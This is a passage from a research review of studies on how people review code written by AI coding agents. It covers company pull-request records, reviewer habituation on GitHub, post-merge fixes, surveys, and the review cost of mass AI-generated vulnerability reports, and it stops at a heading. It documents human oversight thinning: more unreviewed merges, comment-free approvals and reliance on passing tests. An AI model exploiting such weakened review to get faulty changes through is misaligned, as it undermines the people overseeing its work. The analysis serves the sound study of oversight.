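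A better display can also encourage people to run more agents. Long and colleagues had 16 developers complete sets of six short coding tasks with and without a dashboard that showed which agents were working, finished or waiting for an answer. With the dashboard, developers ran 3.25 agents at peak, compared with 2.31 without it, and completed tasks 63% faster. They found it much easier to keep track of the agents but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. The experiment did not measure how many of the agents' mistakes the developers missed. To find out how many agents one person can safely supervise, researchers would have to vary the number of agents and plant the same errors each time.

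## Records from companies that adopted coding agents

Company records cover months of ordinary work rather than a single test session. They show how much code arrived, who reviewed it and how long the reviews took, but not which harmful changes got through. Companies choose when to adopt agents, so researchers have to separate the effect of the agents from the effects of whatever else was changing at the time.

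### How difference-in-differences works

The three main studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted something with the change in a group that didn't. Suppose developers who start using an agent go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues without one go from 20 to 24. The adopters gained ten, but they would probably have gained four anyway, so the estimated effect is six pull requests a month.

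People usually adopt coding agents at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. Researchers count months from each person's start and compare that person with others whose use did not change in those months.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent the adopters would have changed by as much as the comparison group. Similar trends before adoption support this assumption but can't prove it. The assumption fails if developers start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, or if a manager reorganises the team in the same month it adopts the agent. The estimate will be too small if people in the comparison group use AI without the researchers knowing.

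Staggered adoption can also mislead researchers when the effect grows over time. Suppose team A adopts an agent in January and team B in July, and each team's monthly pull requests rise by four in its first six months with the agent and by four more in the next six. Between June and December, both teams' monthly pull requests rise by four, so a researcher who used team A as the comparison for team B would conclude that the agent did nothing for team B. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not adopted yet or never do. But once nearly everyone has adopted, few such people are left, and they may be unusual.

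Review is harder to study than coding when researchers compare developers who adopted an agent with colleagues who did not. Those colleagues also review the additional code, so the comparison can miss the extra review work. Comparing whole firms can include it.

### One company that ordered a doubling of output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on how much AI its developers could use, and the researchers consider their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average.

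The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. In the researchers' main estimate, developers' own adoption and growing use of AI raised the number by about 46%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the method can't determine how much of it AI caused.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates that treated adoption as a single average step ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The two methods that never use earlier adopters for comparison gave the lowest figures, 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. In the comparison group, 36 of the 113 developers had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

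The top quarter of authors by AI use roughly tripled their output after adoption, while light users' output did not increase. The heavy users may have been about to get busier even without AI, but either way a minority of authors probably created much of the new review work.

Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning at least one written comment, fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

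Falling shares of a growing total can be misleading. For every 100 pull requests before the order, the company had about 310 at the end, which implies roughly these numbers:

| What people did with the pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that got no human review rose to about nine times its earlier level. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a written comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Reviewers seem to have kept doing their usual amount of detailed work and handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment.

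In some cases, an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the problems a person would have mentioned. That would explain some of the missing comments, but not the pull requests that nobody reviewed.

Overload may not have been the only cause. Automated review overtook human review within months of the order, well before output per developer doubled. The company may have turned to automated reviewers because they had become available and seemed good enough. The figures on review coverage also have no comparison group, because the change reached all developers at about the same time. That matters because Awan (2026) found in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive even in public projects where no agents were active.

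Substantive review also became slower. Before volume grew, 90% of pull requests that received a substantive review closed within about 63 hours. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped substantive review. A manager who looked only at the overall figure could have mistaken this fall for a solution to the company's review problem.

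He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones waited about 15% longer for their first human review and then took about 20% longer to close. They attracted about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The AI-labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, so the delay may not be due to the label itself.

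### Why merge and revert rates can't settle whether quality held

The company's merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to merge as others. But the merge rate depends partly on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay the same while quality falls if they stop looking for faults.

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are better evidence because they happen after the merge. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the share did not rise among developers who adopted AI. Reverts per developer grew to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer grew to about 1.8 times. If careless review had let through many changes that broke something immediately, there would probably have been more reverts.

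However, developers revert a change only when they notice the fault, trace it to that change and decide undoing the change is the best remedy. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year. Once other code depends on a faulty change, writing a fix is often easier than undoing the change, and AI has reduced the work of writing one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, a larger increase than in total pull requests per developer. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

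The researchers looked for new faults indirectly by checking whether an AI-labelled change was more likely than other changes to be followed by a bug fix from the same developer in the same repository. A fix within seven days was 5.3 percentage points more likely. But a new feature was also 4.8 points more likely, so these developers seem simply to have been busier. The test misses fixes made by other people or after the time limit, and it doesn't show whether a fix was related to the earlier change.

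A sudden collapse in quality is unlikely given these measures, but they are much less useful for detecting rare and serious faults. If less thorough review let through one extra change a year that exposed customers' passwords, the revert rate among tens of thousands of pull requests would barely change. Steady quality also would not show that human oversight was working, because automated reviewers and tests could have caught the faults instead. The company could find out by planting faults and recording whether a person, an automated reviewer or nobody found each one.

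### What happened across hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Buying such a tool involves security checks, legal approval and a small trial. They argue that the length of this process varies for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm planning a large expansion might speed the process up.

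Jellyfish described an early version of the study as covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The researchers measured finished work by the number of issues teams resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. That number rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

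A revision dated 14 November covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a newsletter article on software design, gives its main estimates of what changed after firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
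| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Issues resolved | +13.7% (borderline) |

The new estimate for finished work is higher than the limit in the August version. The difference may come from better agents or more practice with them during the extra months, or from the change in firms. In both versions, finished work grew far less than code.

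Woodruff had written two days earlier that most overloaded teams approve changes without real scrutiny. After reading the revision, he withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm "responds by reading harder". The study's estimates, however, suggest that review labour per line hardly changed. Review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, and the average pull request also had about 6% more lines. This comparison is rough because it divides separate estimates. The much larger rise in active review time may include time spent waiting for authors to revise their work or switching between more changes.

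Firms found some of this labour by moving people away from writing code, and coding labour fell by 22.7%. This helps explain why delays did not grow more. Without added capacity, a 35.7% rise in arrivals would overload the reviewer in the earlier example, who was busy 80% of the time, and the backlog would grow without limit. But review capacity also depends on how many people understand each part of the system, since the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews.

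Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff points out that bug reports are a poor substitute for records of serious failures, and that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. One of the 21 engineers the researchers interviewed did describe outages caused by AI-generated code, and that engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve it.

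### How poorer drafts lengthen review

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model in which AI changes both the number of drafts and their quality. Extra drafts join the queue, and poorer drafts return to it more often.

A calculation with invented rejection rates illustrates the difference. Suppose reviewers send back the same share q of drafts at every reading, including drafts that have been resubmitted. The average pull request then needs 1/(1 − q) readings. If q is 30%, 100 pull requests need about 143 readings. A 35.7% increase in pull requests raises this to about 194. If q also rises to 40%, the total reaches about 226, which is 58% more than at the start. The extra volume adds about 51 readings, and the modest decline in quality adds about 32 more.

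Comments and revisions per draft both rose, which supports the idea that drafts became worse. If agents had only increased the number of drafts, the wait before review would probably have grown, but comments and revisions per draft would have changed little. Neither measures quality directly, however. Reviewers may be more suspicious of code they believe an agent wrote, and authors who understand their own changes less well may need more questions answered. Some of the extra comments may also come from automated reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

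These causes call for different responses. If volume is the problem, a firm can hire or train reviewers, or limit how many changes each author submits. If drafts are worse, it can require authors to test and correct an agent's work before review. More reviewers would also shorten the queue in that case, but they would spend much of their time on corrections the author could have made.

The model also shows why firms may want to weaken review. In a simulation that Woodruff describes, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The simulation does not test whether faster review would catch as many faults. A firm could speed up review with better tests and smaller changes, or by approving more changes automatically, and its approval times would look much the same either way.

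### From code written to software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub. Many people use AI without leaving a public trace, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. They estimated the effects of tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

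Using all three raised commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Comparing commits with releases somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the commit figure includes agents that work alone and the release figure doesn't. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because the agents can't publish software directly. Leaving them out of both figures gives a fairer comparison, with commits up 140% and releases up 30%.

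Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with more human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, so extra code is worth little without extra effort to check and integrate it. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays fixed, their estimate implies that the later stage's output grows by a factor of

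(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on the earlier one's output. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by no more than that. The gain shrinks again at each further stage.

The model assumes that people do not move their effort to the later stages. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study did move people into review, so the limit may be less strict in practice. The researchers used the gap itself to estimate how poorly code substitutes for effort, so their estimate describes the size of the gap but can't show that review caused it.

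Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The increase shrinks most between writing code and opening a pull request, before a colleague could review anything. Some of that drop may reflect developers checking and discarding an agent's work themselves. Agents may also write wordier code, or people may use them for experiments they never intend to share. Colleagues' reviews can explain only the smaller drop between pull requests and releases, and many public projects have just one developer and no separate reviewer.

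Even that smaller drop has other possible causes. A team that publishes a new version every month can put more into each version without publishing more often. Testing, design and decisions about what to build also take time, and a large project may not reach release within the 30 weeks the study covered after adoption. The release figures also cover fewer people, because the researchers could include only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption. Of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters in the commit analysis, 2,800 met that condition.

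The limit may even be outside the development team. The researchers found more new programs in app stores, but total use of new programs in their first three months did not increase in any of the four stores they examined. The extra programs may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them, and faster code review would solve neither problem.

### Why one firm's review thinned while others' slowed

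At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes, and many more changes were merged. Across the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers commented more, and the amount of finished work rose much less than the amount of code. The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

| | He and colleagues | Chen and Stratton, November version | Demirer and colleagues |
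|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | 802 developers at one firm | 720,542 engineers at 655 firms | Over 100,000 developers with public projects |
| Human review | Lower coverage, longer delays | Longer delays, more comments | Not measured |
| Finished work | Not measured | Issues resolved | Releases |
| Sign of faults | Reverts and follow-up fixes | Bug reports | Not measured directly |

Counts of merged pull requests don't measure finished work. Pull requests rose considerably across the 655 firms, so a study that counted only those would have reported a clear success there too, even though the firms resolved only slightly more issues. The same might be true of the single firm, but He and colleagues had no record of the issues it resolved.

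The measures of review may differ for a similar reason. Suppose a team has six easy changes that each need ten minutes of review and four hard ones that each need 40, for an average of 22 minutes. If the team lets software approve the easy ones, the average human review rises to 40 minutes, although nobody reads anything more carefully. A study of coverage would show that human review had fallen from 100% to 40% of changes, while a study of average review time that left out the changes no person reviewed would show that reviews had become longer. This could explain some of the slower, more heavily commented reviews across many firms.

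Some of the difference is probably real, and review rules could explain it. When a person must approve every change, extra code has to wait or get a quicker look. A team that lets software approve changes can avoid the wait, but people then review less of the code. The single firm introduced automatic approval for some changes late in the study, while the interviewed engineer's company added a senior approval. An average across 655 firms could include many firms of both kinds.

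The single firm's target may also have encouraged quick approvals. It counted merged pull requests, so reviewers could help the company reach it by approving changes but not by finding serious flaws. The researchers found little sign that authors were inflating the count. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if authors had been splitting their work to raise the count. But the researchers' tests examined what authors submitted, not how reviewers responded to the pressure to meet the target.

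That firm also used AI unusually heavily. By the end of the study, it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The larger study averages over firms that used agents much less, and it includes months when the agents were weaker. If heavy use eventually displaces human review, other firms may later experience the same. But if the firm's target or approval rules were the main cause, firms with stricter rules could use just as much AI and keep their human reviews, though with longer waits.

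Chen and Stratton's data could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could compare firms that require human approval with firms that don't, at the same level of AI use, and do the same for firms with and without output targets. They would need to count both the changes that nobody reviewed and the time people spent reviewing the rest.

A similar shift could be harder to detect outside software. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields, because AI is more advanced in software than elsewhere. An insurer whose agents draft claims decisions would also lack some of the evidence these studies use. It would have no automatic test for unfair decisions, and customers who don't know that a refusal was wrong may never appeal.

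## Whether reviewers look less closely

Reviews at a company can become less thorough overall even if no individual becomes less careful, for instance because busier people do more of the reviewing. To find out whether individuals become less careful, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Public GitHub repositories make this possible because they record who reviewed each change, when, and what they decided.

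### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews span about seven months, to July 2025, and come from a public dataset of agents' pull requests that *AIDev* (2026) describes. A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or only comment. The researchers grouped the reviews into ten stages, according to how much experience of agents' code the reviewer had by then:

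| Outcome | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |

The median person had 17 reviews, so a tenth of a typical record is one or two reviews. A more reliable comparison splits each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and the approval rate rises less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. With random variation alone, about as many people would have become less approving as more approving.

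Reviewers also wrote less. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first stage to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

The approval rates are shares of reviews, not of pull requests, so they can rise even if reviewers approve the same share of changes. If a reviewer comments on a change twice before approving it, one in three of its reviews is an approval. If the reviewer comments only once before approving the next change, half of its reviews are approvals. Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and about nine of those points came from a fall in comment-only reviews. Part of the rise may therefore reflect shorter exchanges rather than greater leniency.

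### Habituation or better code

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits their results best. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that people who had simply learned to trust agents would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before.

The argument that reviewers look less closely is weak because even a careful reviewer leaves fewer comments when the code is better. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than requests for changes, so the approval rate and the number of comments would probably move in opposite directions whatever the cause.

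All four main agents received updates during 2025, so they may have improved. To test this, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's record. Approvals rose with the number of agent changes the person had reviewed, but hardly at all with the date. However, experience and the date increase together, and a record of 17 reviews is too short to separate their effects well.

Reviewers may also have learned which kinds of work an agent does reliably and concentrated on the rest. That would be sensible if they had judged the agent correctly, and it would explain why they became more lenient towards agents in particular. In January 2025 reviewers approved in 30.7% of their reviews of agents' changes and 37.8% of their reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. By June the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents'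 changes. However, reviewers getting used to agents' code, or a real improvement in that code, could have produced the same pattern. Only 26 people reviewed enough agents' changes both early and late in the period for their own behaviour to be compared over time.

Finally, people may have given agents easier tasks as they learned what agents could do. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, thirty lines that change how a shop charges customers need more care than thirty lines of help text.

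If one agent's improvement explained the trend, approval rates should have risen mainly for that agent. Yu and colleagues checked this using 108 people who had reviewed changes from at least two agents. Approval rates rose by 9.8 points for GitHub Copilot, 9.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 8.7 for Cognition's Devin. They fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. Almost nobody had reviewed enough changes from two agents to show whether the same person treated them differently, and the agents may all have been improving at the same time. Among all repeat reviewers, only Copilot's 9.1-point rise was too large to attribute to chance.

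The choice of reviewers is another difficulty, because people who kept receiving poor changes from an agent may have stopped using it before they had reviewed ten of them. The reviewers who remained would then have better reasons than most to trust agents.

### The same trend without agents

Awan used the same dataset as Yu and colleagues but added a comparison group. She studied 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents became active, and 228 developers in projects where no agents were active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so she attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

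A claim that rests only on a before-and-after change is weak without a comparison group. If people in projects without agents had also become six points more approving over the months that Yu and colleagues studied, exposure to agents could explain less than one point of the 6.7-point rise between the earlier and later halves.

But Awan's result does not rule out habituation. She compared developers before and after agents arrived, whereas habituation would appear as a difference between a developer's tenth and hundredth reviews of agents' changes. The comparison group had only 228 people, so she could also have missed a modest extra decline among developers who worked with agents. People in the comparison group may have used AI privately, in which case AI could have contributed to the wider trend.

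An older kind of automation may also have led reviewers to look less closely. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) examined projects that had adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can automatically run checks on each change. In two of them, Pandas and Spark, reviewers paid less attention to test code afterwards. Three others had so little review of test code before adoption that their figures showed little. Reviewers may leave part of their job to any tool that seems to be doing it, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

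The two studies' findings on human-written code are hard to reconcile. Yu and colleagues found that approvals of this code fell in projects with agents, while Awan found that reviews became more permissive in projects without them. The projects differ, and the measures may too, but it is unclear which trend is more typical.

The cause of lighter reviewing matters less for oversight than for the science. If people everywhere are reviewing less closely, agents' changes get a weaker check than they would have a few years ago, even if agents didn't cause the decline. But the cause does affect which remedy would work. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody sees too many of an agent's changes, but this would do little about a trend that also affects people who never review agents' changes.

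Awan found no sign that developers put less effort into their own work after agents arrived. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and all three of her measures of testing improved slightly.

### Faults that people fixed after the merge

If lighter review lets more faults through, projects should have to repair more of the changes they accept. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for such repairs in popular open-source projects. For each merged change, they searched for a bug fix to at least one of the same files within 30 days. An AI model then judged whether the fix corrected something the earlier change had introduced. A researcher rechecked 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and agreed with the model on 54.

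In the period when the researchers could compare the two groups, 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.7%) needed a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39. The overall rates imply about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged changes for agents than for humans.

The agent that had made the original change also opened about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes. People opened 27%, and other agents opened the rest. Of the agents' fixes whose authorship the researchers could trace, 76% were written entirely by an agent. So agents do much of their own repair work, but a person may still have to notice the fault, ask for a repair and check it. The study did not measure how long people spent on the fixes.

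The researchers also found that, across all projects, changes that later needed fixing had received slightly less review. Within a single project the relationship reversed, and a change with ten times as many review comments and verdicts as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

Both results can be true. Projects that review quickly may also release quickly and fix problems as they go. Within one project, difficult changes get more discussion and contain more faults. Either pattern could hide a benefit from careful review, so we can't tell from these figures how many faults closer reading would have caught.

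Other measures of what happens to code after it is merged give conflicting results. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) found that developers rewrote or removed more of agents' code over time than of human code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those changes were corrections. The fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted were to changes merged by July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

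### Why studies of the same data disagree

Several of these studies use AIDev, yet they seem to describe different worlds. One reason is that they count different things as a review.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report that 61.4% of agents' pull requests received no recorded review. They counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it silently. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. The dataset stores formal verdicts and comments on particular lines separately, and Yu and colleagues studied those. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without writing anything adds to the approval rate in Yu and colleagues' study and may also add to the unreviewed share that Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues report.

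The choice of projects matters as much. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agents' and human-written changes in their sample, the unreviewed share of agents' changes fell to 28.9%, compared with 34.5% for human-written ones. People left a visible comment on 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of human-written changes in these projects. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' changes were unreviewed, so the high overall share mostly reflects which projects use agents heavily.

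Although people participated equally in reviews of both kinds of change, they scrutinized agents' changes less. About 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Excluding these and other commands to automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent changes and 74 per 100 human-written ones, still counting remarks such as "thanks".

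Another finding seems to show the opposite, that people review AI-written code at greater length. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code in 300 projects. Conversations that a person began had 11.8% more rounds if an agent had written the code. Those about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

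The extra comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers read more closely. An agent often writes a reply as well as changing the code, while a human author may change it without replying. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't. Questions aimed at understanding the code made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human-written code. The study could count only conversations that took place, so changes that nobody discussed didn't affect the average.

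The comparisons that researchers made also differ:

| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Verdicts and comments by repeat reviewers | The same people's earlier reviews | More approvals, fewer comments |
| Awan | Speed, detail and leniency of review | Developers in projects without agents | Similar changes in both groups |
| Duma and colleagues | Discussion of each pull request | Human-written changes in the same projects | Similar participation, more instructions to agents |
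| Zhong and colleagues | Length of conversations about code | Human-written code | Slightly longer conversations |

These results are compatible, because people could comment on agents' changes as often as on human-written ones, spend longer exchanging messages with the agent, and still become more approving with experience.

Newer records from a different collection of GitHub projects show humans reviewing a growing share of agent-written changes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that over half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. They describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. But reviews can become more common but less thorough, for instance if a project starts requiring an approval for every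 change.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Both choices are defensible, since the developer did not write the code but did want it finished.

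### What reviewers report

Surveys can measure what repositories don't record, such as whether reviewers think they are doing a good job. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at one large company and then received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. They put each question about how review had changed since AI began writing code to only part of the sample, and for most of the questions discussed below, about 240 to 320 people answered each one.

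| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More, or agree | Less, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews were less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Review is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| The reviewer has less patience and focus | 53% | 19% |
| The reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Descriptions lack needed context | 20% | 47% |
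| The same mistakes recur across changes | 24% | 32% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time, their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. These answers are better evidence of reduced scrutiny than a drop in comments, but they don't show how much scrutiny fell or whether the reviewers' standards had changed.

In the interviews, one developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read trusted colleagues' code less closely, but could no longer tell how much of it they had checked themselves, and so felt obliged to treat every change like an intern's work. AI can therefore give careful reviewers more changes to read and more work on each one.

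Newman and colleagues tested four measures of whether and how often people used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. But 82% of respondents had used AI for review themselves, so there were few non-users to compare them with. Among people asked about AI's drawbacks, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it.

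Some results were more encouraging. Descriptions more often gave the context reviewers needed, and repeated mistakes became rarer. More respondents also said that authors' lack of respect for their time had become less common than said it had become more common. And 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether a change had the right purpose and design. If they commented on fewer lines, that may be partly because AI had already fixed small problems.

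The interviewees were less positive and described the same mistakes coming back month after month. The researchers chose most of them because they reviewed unusually large amounts of code, while the survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code at the company. A small group may carry much of the burden, and an average across all developers would understate what that group experiences. The survey's response rate was only 9%, so people with strong views about review may be overrepresented.

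Other reviewers describe similar limits to their understanding. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if firms think human review is a bottleneck. 82% of respondents said developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand. Yet 58% said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

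*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers who supervise agents directly said they found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

### Where records and self-reports clash

Records and self-reports agree on several points. Developers say they review less thoroughly than they would like, and He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with a substantive review had fallen by almost half at one company. The longer descriptions that Awan found fit the survey respondents' view that descriptions now give more context. Length alone doesn't make a description useful, however, and some of Newman's interviewees complained that AI-written ones left out why the author had made the change.

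The evidence conflicts most clearly on how strictly people treat agents' work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 19.4% would block a human-written change and 43.9% would block an AI-written one. Yet by mid-2025, the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study were approving agents' changes more readily than human ones.

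Both could be accurate if reviewers start out strict and relax with experience. In January 2025, they approved agents' changes less often than human-written ones. Reviewers may also describe the standard they intend to apply, then apply a lower one when the queue is long. Or the strictest reviewers may avoid agents' changes, leaving more tolerant colleagues to give most of the approvals.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, gives some reason to doubt that reviewers are as strict as they say. The researchers asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision and varied whether its label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically clear effect, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions. However, Rahman's respondents said they cared about who would maintain the code, among other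 things, and reviewers have no reason to worry about that when judging a single revision in an experiment.

Neither kind of evidence measures missed faults well. Reviewers can't report faults they never noticed, and when they say that subtly incorrect code has become more common, they are describing code that somebody caught. Their employers often can't supply the missing data, since only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisation tracked faults that reached its customers or live systems.

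Repository records have a related weakness, because a fix, like a revert, appears only after somebody finds the fault. Suppose agents' changes and human-written changes both contained five faults per 100. If people found 74% of the agents' faults but only 47% of the human ones within 30 days, the fix rates would almost exactly match those that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observed. Developers who distrust agents might well check agents' code more closely after the merge. If developers instead trusted agents too much, the fix rates would understate how much worse the agents' code was.

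These studies also provide little evidence about people who approve an agent's actions while it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers know little about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully also look closely at the actions it asks to take. Outside software, basic records of review are often missing. For example, there may be no record of which of an agent's letters to customers a manager read before approving them.

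## People who receive agents' output without asking for it

A firm that gives agents to its developers also pays the people who check the agents' work. If review takes too much time, a manager can hire more reviewers or make authors check more before they submit. When someone sends agents' output to strangers, it takes the sender almost no effort but uses up the recipients' attention, and no manager can balance the work between them.

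### What it costs to send and to review

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet, and is still a lead developer. In a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he quoted an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them cost $128,000, at half an hour of an engineer's time per finding. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to review.

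A firm that scans its own application pays both amounts and can decide whether the scan is worthwhile. Suppose instead that a stranger sends such findings to a project that pays $100 for each valid one. Let p be the chance that a finding is valid, B the reward, c the cost of producing the finding and R the cost of reviewing it. The stranger gains by sending it whenever

pB > c,

but someone who also had to pay for the review would send it only if

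pB > c + R.

With these figures, the stranger profits if just over 0.09% of the findings are valid, while someone who paid both costs would need about 36% to be valid. If 0.1% are valid, the stranger makes about a cent per finding, and the project spends 500 hours on review for each valid one.

Those 500 hours could still be well spent if the valid finding is a serious flaw in software that millions of people use. But the maintainers didn't choose to do this work, and most of the benefit goes to the users.

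### Apache DataFusion's growing queue

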